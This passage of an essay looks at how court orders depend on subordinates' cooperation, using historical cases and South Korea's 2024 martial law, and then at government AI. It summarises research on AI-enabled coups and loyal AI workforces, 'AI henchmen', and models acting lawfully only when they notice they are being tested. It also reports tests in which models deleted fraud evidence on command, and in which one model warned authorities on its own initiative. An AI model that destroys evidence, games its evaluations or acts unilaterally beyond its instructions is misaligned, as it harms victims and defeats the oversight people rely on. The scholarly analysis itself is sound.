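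Soldiers also have particular reasons to obey. Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that American service members have a duty to disobey unlawful orders but are poorly placed to judge a president's. A president can usually cite some statute or constitutional power, which gives the order what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness". Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defense unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known, while soldiers who refuse an order risk punishment if it was lawful. Ghiotto cites a service member who refused an anthrax vaccination because he thought the order was unlawful. The military courts disagreed, and he received thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

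A court order ought to make a soldier's decision easier, because he can rely on a judge's legal judgment instead of his own, but only if he knows about the order and believes it applies to him. The Justice Department's unused 1958 notice would have told Arkansas guardsmen that there was a court order and that it applied to them.

### The four cases side by side

| | Worcester (1832) | Merryman (1861) | Little Rock (1957) | Alabama (1963) |
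|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the court ordered | A Georgia trial court | General Cadwalader | The school board; later Governor Faubus and two Guard officers | The university and Governor Wallace |
| Who disobeyed or obstructed | The Georgia court, backed by the governor | Cadwalader; unknown soldiers kept the marshal out | Arkansas guardsmen, then a mob | Wallace |
| On whose command | Nobody's, as far as the record shows | Cadwalader relied on Lincoln's authorization; nobody knows who gave the order at the gate | Faubus commanded the Guard; nobody commanded the mob | His own |
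| Who enforced the order | Nobody | A marshal tried and failed | City police, then paratroopers and the federalized Guard | Justice Department officials, then the federalized Guard |
| Whether a subordinate refused | None recorded | None recorded | One policeman, who was protecting the students | None recorded |
| What decided the outcome | A pardon during the nullification crisis | Taney gave up against a stronger force | Eisenhower sent troops and took over the Guard | Kennedy took over the Guard |

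State officials obstructed the courts in three of these cases, and the federal Army did so in one. No leader's defiance failed because his subordinates refused to take part. The one open refusal in the table, by a Little Rock policeman, made the court order harder to carry out. The absence of refusals in 1832 and 1861 is weak evidence that subordinates agreed, because nobody recorded what the keeper at Milledgeville or the guard at Fort McHenry thought.

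The guardsmen of Arkansas and Alabama are better evidence. In both states they obeyed a governor who was obstructing a federal court, and then a president who was enforcing its orders. Most of Mississippi's guardsmen also reported for duty in 1962, although their governor was fighting the order they had to enforce. The most likely explanation is that most guardsmen in all three states accepted whoever lawfully commanded the Guard at the time.

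This obedience is a problem for anyone who relies on subordinates to stop a defiant governor. But it also made enforcement work in 1957 and 1963, because Eisenhower and Kennedy could count on men whose opinions they had good reason to doubt. If guardsmen had refused every order they thought wrong, many would have refused to protect the students, and General Walker might have left his post.

Enforcing a court order also takes people, and often more of them than defying it. At Fort McHenry, a guard and a messenger were enough to stop a marshal, while keeping one student at the University of Mississippi took thousands of troops. A judge who orders something unpopular also depends on many people, any of whom may fail to show up for work.

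In Arkansas and Alabama, the outcome changed when the president replaced the governor as the Guard's commander. That remedy works only against a state. In 1861, no higher executive could have taken command of Fort McHenry from Lincoln. If a president disobeys a court today, the Guard, the Army and the marshals all answer to that president, and a judge has to seek compliance from each of them separately.

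The tools Noll recommends for this situation mostly affect individuals. Judges could strip officials of their immunity, fine them personally and seek professional discipline against them before trying to arrest anyone. In terms of the illustration, each of these measures lowers the chance that a given person cooperates. A government lawyer who might lose his license has a reason to refuse that the president cannot easily remove, though Parrillo's history of blocked and trivial fines suggests that judges have seldom carried out such threats against federal officials. According to Lawfare, Noll expects a long conflict between the branches. If so, the many people whose cooperation is needed would have more time to refuse than they had in the Merryman case, which lasted three days in court.

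### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea offers the best recent evidence that refusals matter, though the dispute there began with a legislature, not a court. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police and voted to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it within hours. Three days later, OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024) reported that the defense minister had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out and that the military had refused. Forethought says the commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse.

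Contrary to that account, the commanders carried out much of the plan. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), a Seoul court convicted five of them in September 2026 for sending troops to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and for organizing teams to arrest politicians. It sentenced them to between nine and eighteen years in prison.

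Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Army's special forces, received the lightest sentence. He told a parliamentary committee a week after the declaration that Yoon had called him on a secure phone and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak asked his field commanders whether they could fire warning shots or cut the electricity, and they said no. Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* also quotes Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded a special forces unit at the Assembly. Kim said he had warned Kwak that pushing further would be dangerous, and that Kwak had replied, "Understood, do not proceed."

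Both men had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. The former defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, denied that anyone had ordered lawmakers removed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders, ex-spy agency official testify against president* (2025) reports his claim that he told commanders to get the *yowon* (commandos) out of the building, not the *euiwon* (lawmakers). His version is hard to believe, since another officer, Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, testified that his own general had ordered him to go in and pull lawmakers out (Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*).

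If Kwak's account is accurate, he obeyed the order to send troops but refused the order to use force on lawmakers. The refusal began with his subordinates, and he joined it after asking for their advice. This fits Singh's theory fairly well, because each officer learned that the others were unwilling before anyone had to act alone. It also suggests that an official's probability of obeying depends on the order, since the same man may be almost certain to deploy his unit but quite unlikely to break down a door.

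Other people slowed Yoon's martial law plan. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) credits Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the military helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose, which delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. Seven legal officers at the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps reported that the martial law order was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a telephone order from Yoon to help with arrests.

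Won believes that Kim's 40-minute delay gave enough lawmakers time to reach the Assembly. That is plausible, but the troops still had more than an hour between the helicopters landing at 11:40 p.m. and the lawmakers calling for an end to martial law at 1:02 a.m. The delay would probably not have been enough if the soldiers inside had been willing to use force. Kim's refusal does matter for the model, which assumes that a replacement arrives instantly, because a leader in a hurry may not have time to find another colonel.

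Kim was also doing his ordinary job, which was to ask the purpose of a flight across the city. John G. Park did something similar in 1831 when he certified the Georgia court's record, which helped the Supreme Court review Worcester's conviction. An official who follows a routine procedure does not have to see himself as resisting anyone, and may find following it easier than refusing openly.

Colonel Cho's case shows how hard it can be to recognize a refusal. Won praises him for telling his troops to wait outside Yeouido, the island where the Assembly stands, and not to cross Seogang Bridge. One special prosecutor judged that Cho had been passive or had in effect refused, and did not charge him. But a second team of prosecutors indicted him in August 2026 for taking an important part in the insurrection. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the team said he had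 assembled a task force, told units to bring batons and failed to order an immediate withdrawal after his general told him to remove lawmakers. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that he had the waiting soldiers leave their firearms in the vehicles.

Cho's lawyers say he thought the operation was an unannounced counterterrorism drill and deliberately held his men at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. Leaving the guns behind could support either side, since it made the soldiers less dangerous but also prepared them to handle a crowd. An officer who quietly stalls protects himself from his commander that night, but he leaves little evidence for his defense if he is later prosecuted.

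Korean courts have struggled with Thompson's problem of many hands for two years, including in cases against senior officials. In November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's conviction for aiding the declaration, ruling that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help, although it left other findings against him in place (WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*).

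After the soldiers had held back, Yoon still found people who would obey his unlawful orders. Weeks after lawmakers impeached him, he used presidential security forces to resist officers who came to arrest him. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his conviction for this and other offenses in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The guards had a narrower task than the soldiers at the Assembly and a closer tie to the man giving the order. Their position was much like that of the soldiers who turned away Taney's marshal, who also only had to keep someone out.

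The South Korean case therefore supports a limited version of the many-hands argument. The refusals mattered because the order was extreme, the lawmakers needed only a few hours and the illegality was unusually plain. ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that no judge dissented on the merits when the court later removed Yoon from office. Most defiance of a court involves more routine acts, such as a late filing or a locked door, and the official giving the order usually has a legal theory to justify it.

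The prison sentences may make Korean officers more careful next time. O'Keefe and his colleagues list fear of later prosecution as one reason American officials might refuse. But a US president can pardon federal crimes before leaving office, so an officer has to guess whether the president will protect him.

### Refusals that leave no record

A leader who expects his subordinates to refuse an order may never give it. The four cases cannot show how often this happens, because they are famous for confrontations that took place. Davidson argues that leaders who want to seize power can try only what their supporters will accept. He adds that American service members strongly expect one another to obey the Constitution. If he is right, much of the effect of needing many people's cooperation is that officials drop plans early or never write them down.

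Parrillo finds that presidents since the late nineteenth century have generally obeyed court orders. This fits the view that defiance needs many people's cooperation, but it would fit equally well if presidents obeyed because they thought they should, or because they feared Congress and the voters. Counting subordinates' open refusals would understate their influence, but unrecorded refusals cannot serve as evidence of it.

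Judges also hold back when they expect others to refuse their orders. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Taney knew that the military would ignore any order he issued. The soldiers at Fort McHenry therefore never had to decide whether to free Merryman.

Faubus may have made a similar calculation in 1958. He had learned that a president could take control of his guardsmen and use them against him. When he resisted integration again, he closed the high schools by statute, which required no soldiers. The record does not prove that this was his reason, and the fact that he had a willing legislature could also explain his choice.

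The clearest written record of such a calculation is the Army's 1957 estimate of how many Arkansas guardsmen would answer a federal call if they might have to oppose the state's police. The Army sent paratroopers first, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

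## What changes when software does the officials' work

A leader who doubts his subordinates, as the Army doubted some Arkansas guardsmen in 1957, can try to persuade them, replace them or arrange to need fewer of them. Software makes the last option easier. Several legal scholars and AI researchers therefore fear that courts will lose power to government AI systems, meaning AI systems that do executive-branch work officials would otherwise do. Their argument applies much better to some of the jobs involved in carrying out a court order than to others, and software might have helped the court in a few of the historical confrontations.

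### The case that automation weakens courts

O'Keefe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that better AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts unless somebody acts to prevent it. An AI system would have none of officials' reasons to refuse an unlawful order. They expect its makers to optimize it to obey its superiors, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires something else.

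They expect fewer leaks for a similar reason. A government AI system would have to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work. They also worry that a system could act against thousands of people before a judge hears a request to stop it. Those people could then only sue afterward, and damages against the federal government are hard to win. Georgia did something similar without computers when it hanged George Tassel before the Supreme Court could hear his appeal. Finally, they think it will be harder to trace an act to the government. People can usually find out whether a man making an arrest is a federal officer, but they may not be able to find out who is running a program that breaks into a rival politician's files.

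Alan Rozenshtein, one of the three, is more specific about how a president would gain control. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a published 2025 lecture that draws partly on his time as a Justice Department lawyer, he says that nobody can really govern nearly three million federal employees, who can delay directives, misread them or simply not know what the president wants. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, used to the Army, would give orders in the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". The Army carried out Eisenhower's order at Little Rock in less than a day, but civilian departments are harder to direct.

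Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this practical limit. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it to see whether he would probably approve. The model could also produce a presidential "opinion" on questions he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels. Aides would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. Rozenshtein also imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends ICE officers after all of them. The president would then have in practice the control that believers in the unitary executive theory say he has in law. Rozenshtein asks those believers to consider whether bureaucratic friction was protecting the country from tyranny.

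Rozenshtein believes today's technology is enough for his scheme, mainly because it supervises officials without replacing them. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI model made by Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. Rozenshtein points out that the same tool could look for dissent. A clerk who quietly delays an unlawful order relies on nobody noticing, and a model that checked every file would remove that protection.

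Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced officials altogether. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI could end this dependence if leaders made an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to themselves. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, demands that they put his directives first and allows only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but he replaces people with software anyway, and the courts, under pressure, let him. They say all this depends on AI far more advanced than any that existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

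Davidson and his coauthors, writing for Forethought, do not expect government systems to be slavishly loyal, even without new rules. They expect pressure on developers to make the systems follow the law, but fear that a determined leader will overcome it. O'Keefe and his coauthors assume the systems will be obedient unless the law forbids it. The disagreement matters for courts because, if Davidson's group is right, a president would have to demand an obedient system in public, and opponents could fight the demand. Under O'Keefe's assumption, an agency could end up with one simply by buying what was on sale.

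### What agencies were using in 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counted 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies in 2025, up 105 percent in a year, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 percent, because it counted more uses in 2024 than OMB did, and attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting rules. Common uses include summarizing text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Brookings classifies 170 uses at the Justice Department and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security as supporting law enforcement.

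A judge could learn little from this inventory about whether software had helped officials disobey her. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk. Brookings notes that the count also leaves out DOGE's activities. Agencies must explain how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, but the entries for more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information.

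The definition of high impact also changed. Under President Biden, the extra requirements covered AI that controlled or "significantly influence[d]" an outcome. Under the Trump administration, they cover AI whose output is "the principal basis" for one. Agencies dropped 32 uses from the stricter category between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, they reasoned that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, but an officer who makes an arrest after seeing an AI system's output can always say that it was not the principal basis.

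Accounts of the wrongful arrest of Nain Vasquez Gonzalez, such as the one in AframNews, do not name the facial-recognition software on the agents' phones. ICE and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify that compares a face with hundreds of millions of government records. In Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, three advocacy groups say that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times and that ICE officials have treated a match as settling someone's citizenship, even when a birth certificate contradicts it. This is an accusation by groups that campaign against the program, not a finding, but it fits the way agents ignored Gonzalez's identification.

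Of the recent contempt cases, Vasquez Gonzalez's comes closest to one in which a computer kept a forbidden practice going, but the resemblance is weak. The contempt order, reproduced in Habeas Dockets' *Vasquez Gonzalez v. ODDO* (2025), lists violations of two court orders. The first was issued on April 28, before the arrest, and the second on July 20, during the dispute about what had happened. Agents decided to rely on the software in June, and people failed to hand over evidence in July. Software connected to the court's records might even have prevented the arrest by warning the agents that a judge had already released Vasquez Gonzalez.

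### The jobs between the order and the door

Delivering the order is the easiest job to automate, and courts have mostly automated it. In November 2025 the court in Gonzalez's case still gave copies of his petition to the marshals to serve, and their confirmation arrived the following March, almost two months after the government had answered. Judge Kelly later issued several orders as short text entries on the electronic docket.

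Failures to carry out court orders now tend to occur between the government's lawyer and the jailer. A Minnesota judge held a government lawyer, Matthew Isihara, in contempt over a released man's identification documents. Isihara had not promptly forwarded her order to ICE, which released the man in Texas instead of flying him back to Minnesota, and the man spent a night in a shelter. Isihara said the case had "slipped through the cracks", according to CBS News' *Judge who held government lawyer in contempt blasts DOJ's handling of immigration*. A simple program could have sent the order to the detention center and recorded its arrival. With such a program, Burke could no longer say she had not received an order. But if she still kept Adams, the judge would need a marshal to seize her.

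A records system could also log every door and transfer at Burke's detention center, so that the judge could check whether Adams was still inside. Current records are not very reliable. In December 2025 Judge Gary Brown of New York threatened the government with contempt after receiving a "demonstrably false" account of a prisoner's movements. According to that account, ICE moved the man between two places in eight minutes, although The New Republic's *Trump Judge Threatens to Hold Government in Contempt Over ICE* reports that the drive takes about 35. Bad records become more dangerous when software acts on them. Nichole Black, the ICE official in the Colorado case, relied on information that Ramon Quintero Alvarez faced criminal charges, which prosecutors had dropped six months earlier. A person could have called the court to check, but a system that rearrested people automatically would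 do so only if someone had built in that step.

The custodian's job is harder to divide. Software could match the order to Adams's file, look for any other lawful ground for holding him and tell an officer to unlock the cell, probably faster than a clerk would. But if headquarters ran the software, Burke might no longer have the power to let Adams out, and an order naming her would reach the wrong person. The judge would have to find the person who could change the system, perhaps an official in Washington or a contractor's engineer. According to Brookings, contractors had a part in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies described the development to OMB.

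A person would still have to answer for a violation, because a judge cannot jail a program, and a program does not feel the shame that Parrillo thinks makes officials comply. The law professor Ashley Deeks expects that person to be hard to identify in national security work. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), she writes that AI moves power from agency lawyers to the engineers who decide what a system should prioritize, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for its errors. She mentions Volvo as one of the few organizations to accept responsibility in advance, for accidents involving its self-driving cars.

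Keeping a marshal out is the task best suited to automation because it requires nobody to act. A human guard may recognize the marshal, read the court's paper or start to worry about his own liability. A locked gate with a list of approved visitors removes those possibilities. But an unguarded gate is weaker than Fort McHenry was, because a locksmith can open it. Burke's armed guards can stop a marshal and six deputies.

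Physical force is the hardest part of the work to hand over to software. Rozenshtein cites an AI-controlled F-16 that has fought human pilots in mock dogfights, but holding a prison corridor or bringing nine students through a crowd is a very different task. For now, software mostly advises the person who makes the arrest. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a planned app for officers at more than 1,000 local agencies. An officer would photograph someone, and the app would return either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The officer would still decide what to do next.

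That officer could in principle refuse, but the app gives him an excuse for going along. Rozenshtein warns that people required to approve a machine's decisions can end up rubber-stamping them. Software can also weaken the many-hands argument by reducing the number of people needed, even if it doesn't replace them all. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Defense Department's AI system for analyzing video, now do work that used to take 2,000. A leader can probably find 20 analysts who will not object, but if he needs 2,000, he more or less has to take whoever is available.

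### The four cases with software in them

As a thought experiment, suppose that modern software did one of the jobs in each historical case and that everything else stayed the same.

In Georgia, software could have replaced the clerk of the Gwinnett court. A filing system that automatically logged every document would have given Worcester's lawyers the dated entry that the court refused to make when they brought the Supreme Court's mandate, and with it a stronger case for a second order when the justices returned in January 1833. But the state would have run the system. Governor Lumpkin could have had an administrator change a setting to block every transfer of records to Washington, and the justices might never have received the copy that John G. Park certified.

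If software had also replaced the keeper at Milledgeville, and had opened the cell when the Supreme Court ruled for Worcester, he would have walked out that spring. Georgia probably would not have built it that way, because its leaders denied that the Court had any authority over their criminal cases. Even if an earlier, friendlier government had, Lumpkin could have sent the Georgia Guard to arrest Worcester outside, much as ICE officers waited for Quintero Alvarez.

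An automatic gate at Fort McHenry would have kept the marshal out just as the guard did in 1861. As far as anyone knows, the soldiers there never wavered, so replacing them with a gate would not have left Taney worse off. Historians might have learned from the gate's log who had set it to refuse visitors, which would have answered the question Tillman could not. Taney could not have used the log, though, because it would have been inside the fort.

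The bigger change would have come earlier, when somebody turned Lincoln's order of April 27 into instructions for a computer. The order did not cover a judge's ruling against the suspension. Soldiers could work with that gap, but a programmer would have had to decide what the software did when a writ arrived. He could have asked Lincoln, whose answer would have settled whether the president meant his officers to ignore judges. Otherwise he would have made a constitutional decision himself, which is roughly the shift of power toward engineers that Deeks describes.

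If 270 armed machines had surrounded Central High School in place of the Arkansas guardsmen, they would have blocked Elizabeth Eckford just as the men did. When Eisenhower federalized the Guard, the Army would have had no opinions to survey, and he might not have needed paratroopers. But the machines would have responded to whoever held the passwords. Faubus's refusal to act on the president's call did not matter in 1957 because the Guard accepted its new commander. A governor who kept the passwords could have left the machines in front of the school after losing the legal right to command them. Forethought describes a similar gap in its military scenario, where developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

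An enrollment system is the best example of software that might have helped a court. If James Meredith could have registered from home through a system the university ran under the court's order, Governor Barnett could not have stopped him by blocking his way. Something close to this happened in Alabama without computers. James Hood said he and Vivian Malone had registered before Wallace stood at the door.

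Being enrolled did not make a student safe, however, as Autherine Lucy had found at Alabama in 1956. The rioters at Oxford objected to Meredith's presence on campus, and he had to be there to attend classes. Barnett could also have told an administrator to delete Meredith's record, which would have been quicker than blocking a road and much less visible, with no crowd or cameras. But a judge could have ordered the administrator by name to restore the record, and anyone with access could have checked within minutes whether he had.

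Software would have helped the courts most where the institution using it was willing to obey and outsiders were obstructing the ruling, as with the Little Rock school board and the University of Alabama. Software would mostly have made resistance easier where the institution itself was resisting, as in Georgia and at Fort McHenry.

### Replies to the case against automation

Some of the officials whose discretion automation would remove have used it badly. Rozenshtein concedes that consistent decisions by software might be more accurate and more just than those of millions of fallible officials, and the history of the South appears to support him. Yet the people who defied the courts there were mostly in charge. Georgia's judges, Faubus, Barnett and Wallace made the decisions, and their subordinates carried them out. Automating the subordinates' jobs would have left the governors in office.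 Lower officials' discretion did some harm, as when a Little Rock city judge freed thirteen white defendants, but it also produced Park's certificate.

The reply is stronger when the problem is neglect. Software that tracked deadlines and forwarded orders would prevent many of the late filings and releases in Lawfare's count. It would also make it harder for an office to excuse a lapse by saying that it forgot. In Isihara's case, Judge Laura Provinzino wrote that the government had blamed its workload "again, and again, and again".

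The rearrests in Colorado followed a policy, so software would not have prevented them, but they help in judging the claim that software leaves records. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man* (2026), Black said her instruction came from Rasper through a deputy director, George Valdez. Judge Sweeney traced it that far, and back to Rasper's conversations with colleagues in Minnesota, by putting officials under oath. If the policy had been a rule in a computer system, a log might have shown her who entered it and when, but it probably would not have recorded the conversations with Minnesota.

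A log is also only useful to a judge who can get it. The planned police app would attach a location to every photograph, which is the kind of evidence Gonzalez's lawyer needed. But in his case, the judge could not even get the body-camera footage. Records the government holds can go missing in similar ways whether a clerk or a program makes them. Brookings adds that administrators can trace an unexpected result from an ordinary database query step by step, while an AI system's reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce. A judge would therefore learn more from a simple program with fixed rules than from the advanced systems that worry O'Keefe and his colleagues.

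The most hopeful reply is that a court can stop a single system with one injunction, whereas the Cherokee would have had to enforce the Worcester ruling one case at a time. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a federal judge in Washington recently struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter information and checking it against immigration databases. Nobody had to sue separately for each voter. The Colorado rearrests were much more scattered. *Judge blasts ICE over "ridiculous" justification for migrant arrest* (Rahman, 2026) reports that another judge there, S. Kato Crews, had to order the release of Edgardo Garcia Vargas, whom ICE had arrested minutes after an earlier court-ordered release. If a program had selected these people for rearrest, one change to it could have stopped the practice everywhere.

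One injunction is enough only if there is one system, but agencies copy data. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, cites court records in Maine showing that ICE's data on a person can feed border screening. A judge who ordered ICE to stop using a wrongly compiled file might find that border officers already had it. Or the government could build a slightly different system and claim that the order did not cover it, as Faubus turned from soldiers to school-closing laws. Software also spreads a policy as fast as it spreads a correction. The rearrest policy spread by word of mouth, but a software update could have brought it to every ICE office on the same day.

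### A supplier that refused

Companies that sell AI to the government can also refuse to cooperate. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not allow its AI in surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. Government Executive found Anthropic's model Claude listed 25 times in the federal inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

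A supplier's refusal can have more effect than an official's. If one guardsman at Little Rock had stepped aside, the man next to him could have closed the gap, but a company can withhold every copy of its product at once. It also has other customers and does not depend on a government salary, though it may lose a great deal of business.

The administration's response shows the limit of this power, because a government can replace a supplier much as it replaces a reluctant clerk. The inventory lists 102 uses of versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and other companies sell similar models. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent providers, so that no single company or leader can control all of it. This is sensible protection against a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, but it also makes a provider that refuses easier to replace. If a model is openly available, there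 may be no provider able to refuse. Anyone can download and run Meta's Llama, the model DOGE used, for free, so Meta could not stop the government from using it on employees' messages, as Rozenshtein points out.

Anthropic's dispute did not involve a court order either. The company objected to whole categories of use, some of which the government could argue were lawful, and the Pentagon reasonably complained that elected officials should decide how to defend the country. A supplier that refused to help officials disobey a judge would have a stronger case, because a court would already have decided the legal question. But it would have to know that its product was being used that way. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, through a contract with the software company Palantir.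 A company whose model reaches an agency through another contractor may not be able to tell whether a file the model helps process belongs to a prisoner like Adams, whom a judge has ordered released.

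## Designing government AI systems to obey court orders

Once a supplier has delivered a system, how the system responds to an unlawful instruction depends on how its makers built it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) proposed that government AI systems should refuse such instructions. But obeying a court often takes more than refusal, because someone or something still has to carry out what the court ordered.

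### What law-following AI means

A law-following AI works loyally for its principal, the person or body that gives it instructions, but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. They compare the henchman to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who cares about the law only for what it might do to him. A henchman running Burke's detention center might release Adams if the judge was watching and the fines were high. If it could move him unnoticed to another center under a misspelled name, it would do that instead.

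Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating legal rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary English, so O'Keefe and colleagues would build in a general disposition to follow the law. They care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and about basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and would not insist that systems follow every law. They would probably also let a system take some legal risks, because it is not always clear in advance how a law applies.

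They consider two ways for a system to judge whether an act is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule, provided the prediction ignores any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. Federal judges do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would read state law. The method fails on questions that never reach a court, and many of the rules that bind the executive branch raise such questions.

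A release order avoids most of this difficulty, because the judge has already ruled. But a system that only refuses illegal instructions could refuse to transfer Adams and still leave him in his cell. To free him, it would need a duty to act. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the law now imposes duties only on persons, so an AI has no legal duty to follow it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats this gap as less important in practice, since an agent's actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status. The gap matters even less for a release order, because the order already binds Burke, and the system only has to do what she must do.

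*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that proposals of this kind rely on the common law of principals and agents and leave out other legal traditions, including civil law. Spain, a civil-law country, provides a partial answer, since its investment funds can be sued or fined without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) uses these funds as a model for giving AI agents duties.

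### Why government is the main case

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far private users should have to use law-following AI systems, but they are confident that governments should. They give the example of a state prisoner who insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the man's medicine, and he loses much of his sight. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison had sent the same false note, he would have no one to sue. The civil rights statute covers only a "person", so he could not sue the AI system. The medical staff were deceived, and in the example the state is immune.

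O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court order telling an official to keep his AI system within the law is a poor way to fill this gap unless the system itself follows injunctions. An AI henchman would look for ways to benefit the official without exposing him to contempt.

In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge, England. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works, organized the workshop, so many participants may already have been sympathetic to the idea. Still, the point about deterrence is hard to deny, since a program can't go to prison or lose a pension.

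### How current models behave

Tests of existing models suggest that whether a model will destroy evidence on command depends heavily on its makers' choices. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers ran each model ten times through a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages about fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 always complied, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, consistently refused. All of these models have newer successors, so the results are weak evidence about the systems an agency would buy now, but they show that refusal was achievable. Sonnet 4 also sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities, which many agencies would regard as a leak.

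The wording of an AI system's instructions also matters. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents broke copyright rules much less often when their instructions mentioned intellectual property, and that open-weights and proprietary models diverged sharply when the instructions dismissed it. Agents and human participants had similar violation rates under neutral instructions, but when both were told to respect intellectual property, the agents chose copyrighted material substantially more often than the people did. Copyright rules are very different from court orders, but the result suggests that an administrator could weaken a system's respect for the law by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions.

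Hernandez Delgado raises a more basic problem, which she calls "performative compliance". A model may behave lawfully during tests because it has learned what testers want, but behave differently when oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models recognized that they were being tested and changed their behavior, and she warns that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real reason for an action. She also argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why developers could instill respect for the law more easily than moral values.

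She is right about that, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods cannot guarantee a law-following system. Their better argument is that the law has a public legitimacy that a company's moral values lack, because legislatures enact laws and courts settle disputes about them.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether a system should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. A system that followed only the letter could release Adams and have officers arrest him on the sidewalk, as ICE did in Colorado. Following the spirit would require the moral and social judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that systems use legal principles and methods as well as rules. This might help with the sidewalk case, but it would be harder to test. If the meaning of a court order is unclear, the judge can be asked to clarify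 it.

### One release order, step by step

In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether executive-branch AI could be designed to comply automatically with court orders, and leave the question open. Adams's case can serve as a test. Suppose that software at headquarters now keeps the records and controls the doors at Burke's detention center, and that the judge orders Adams's release by noon on Friday.

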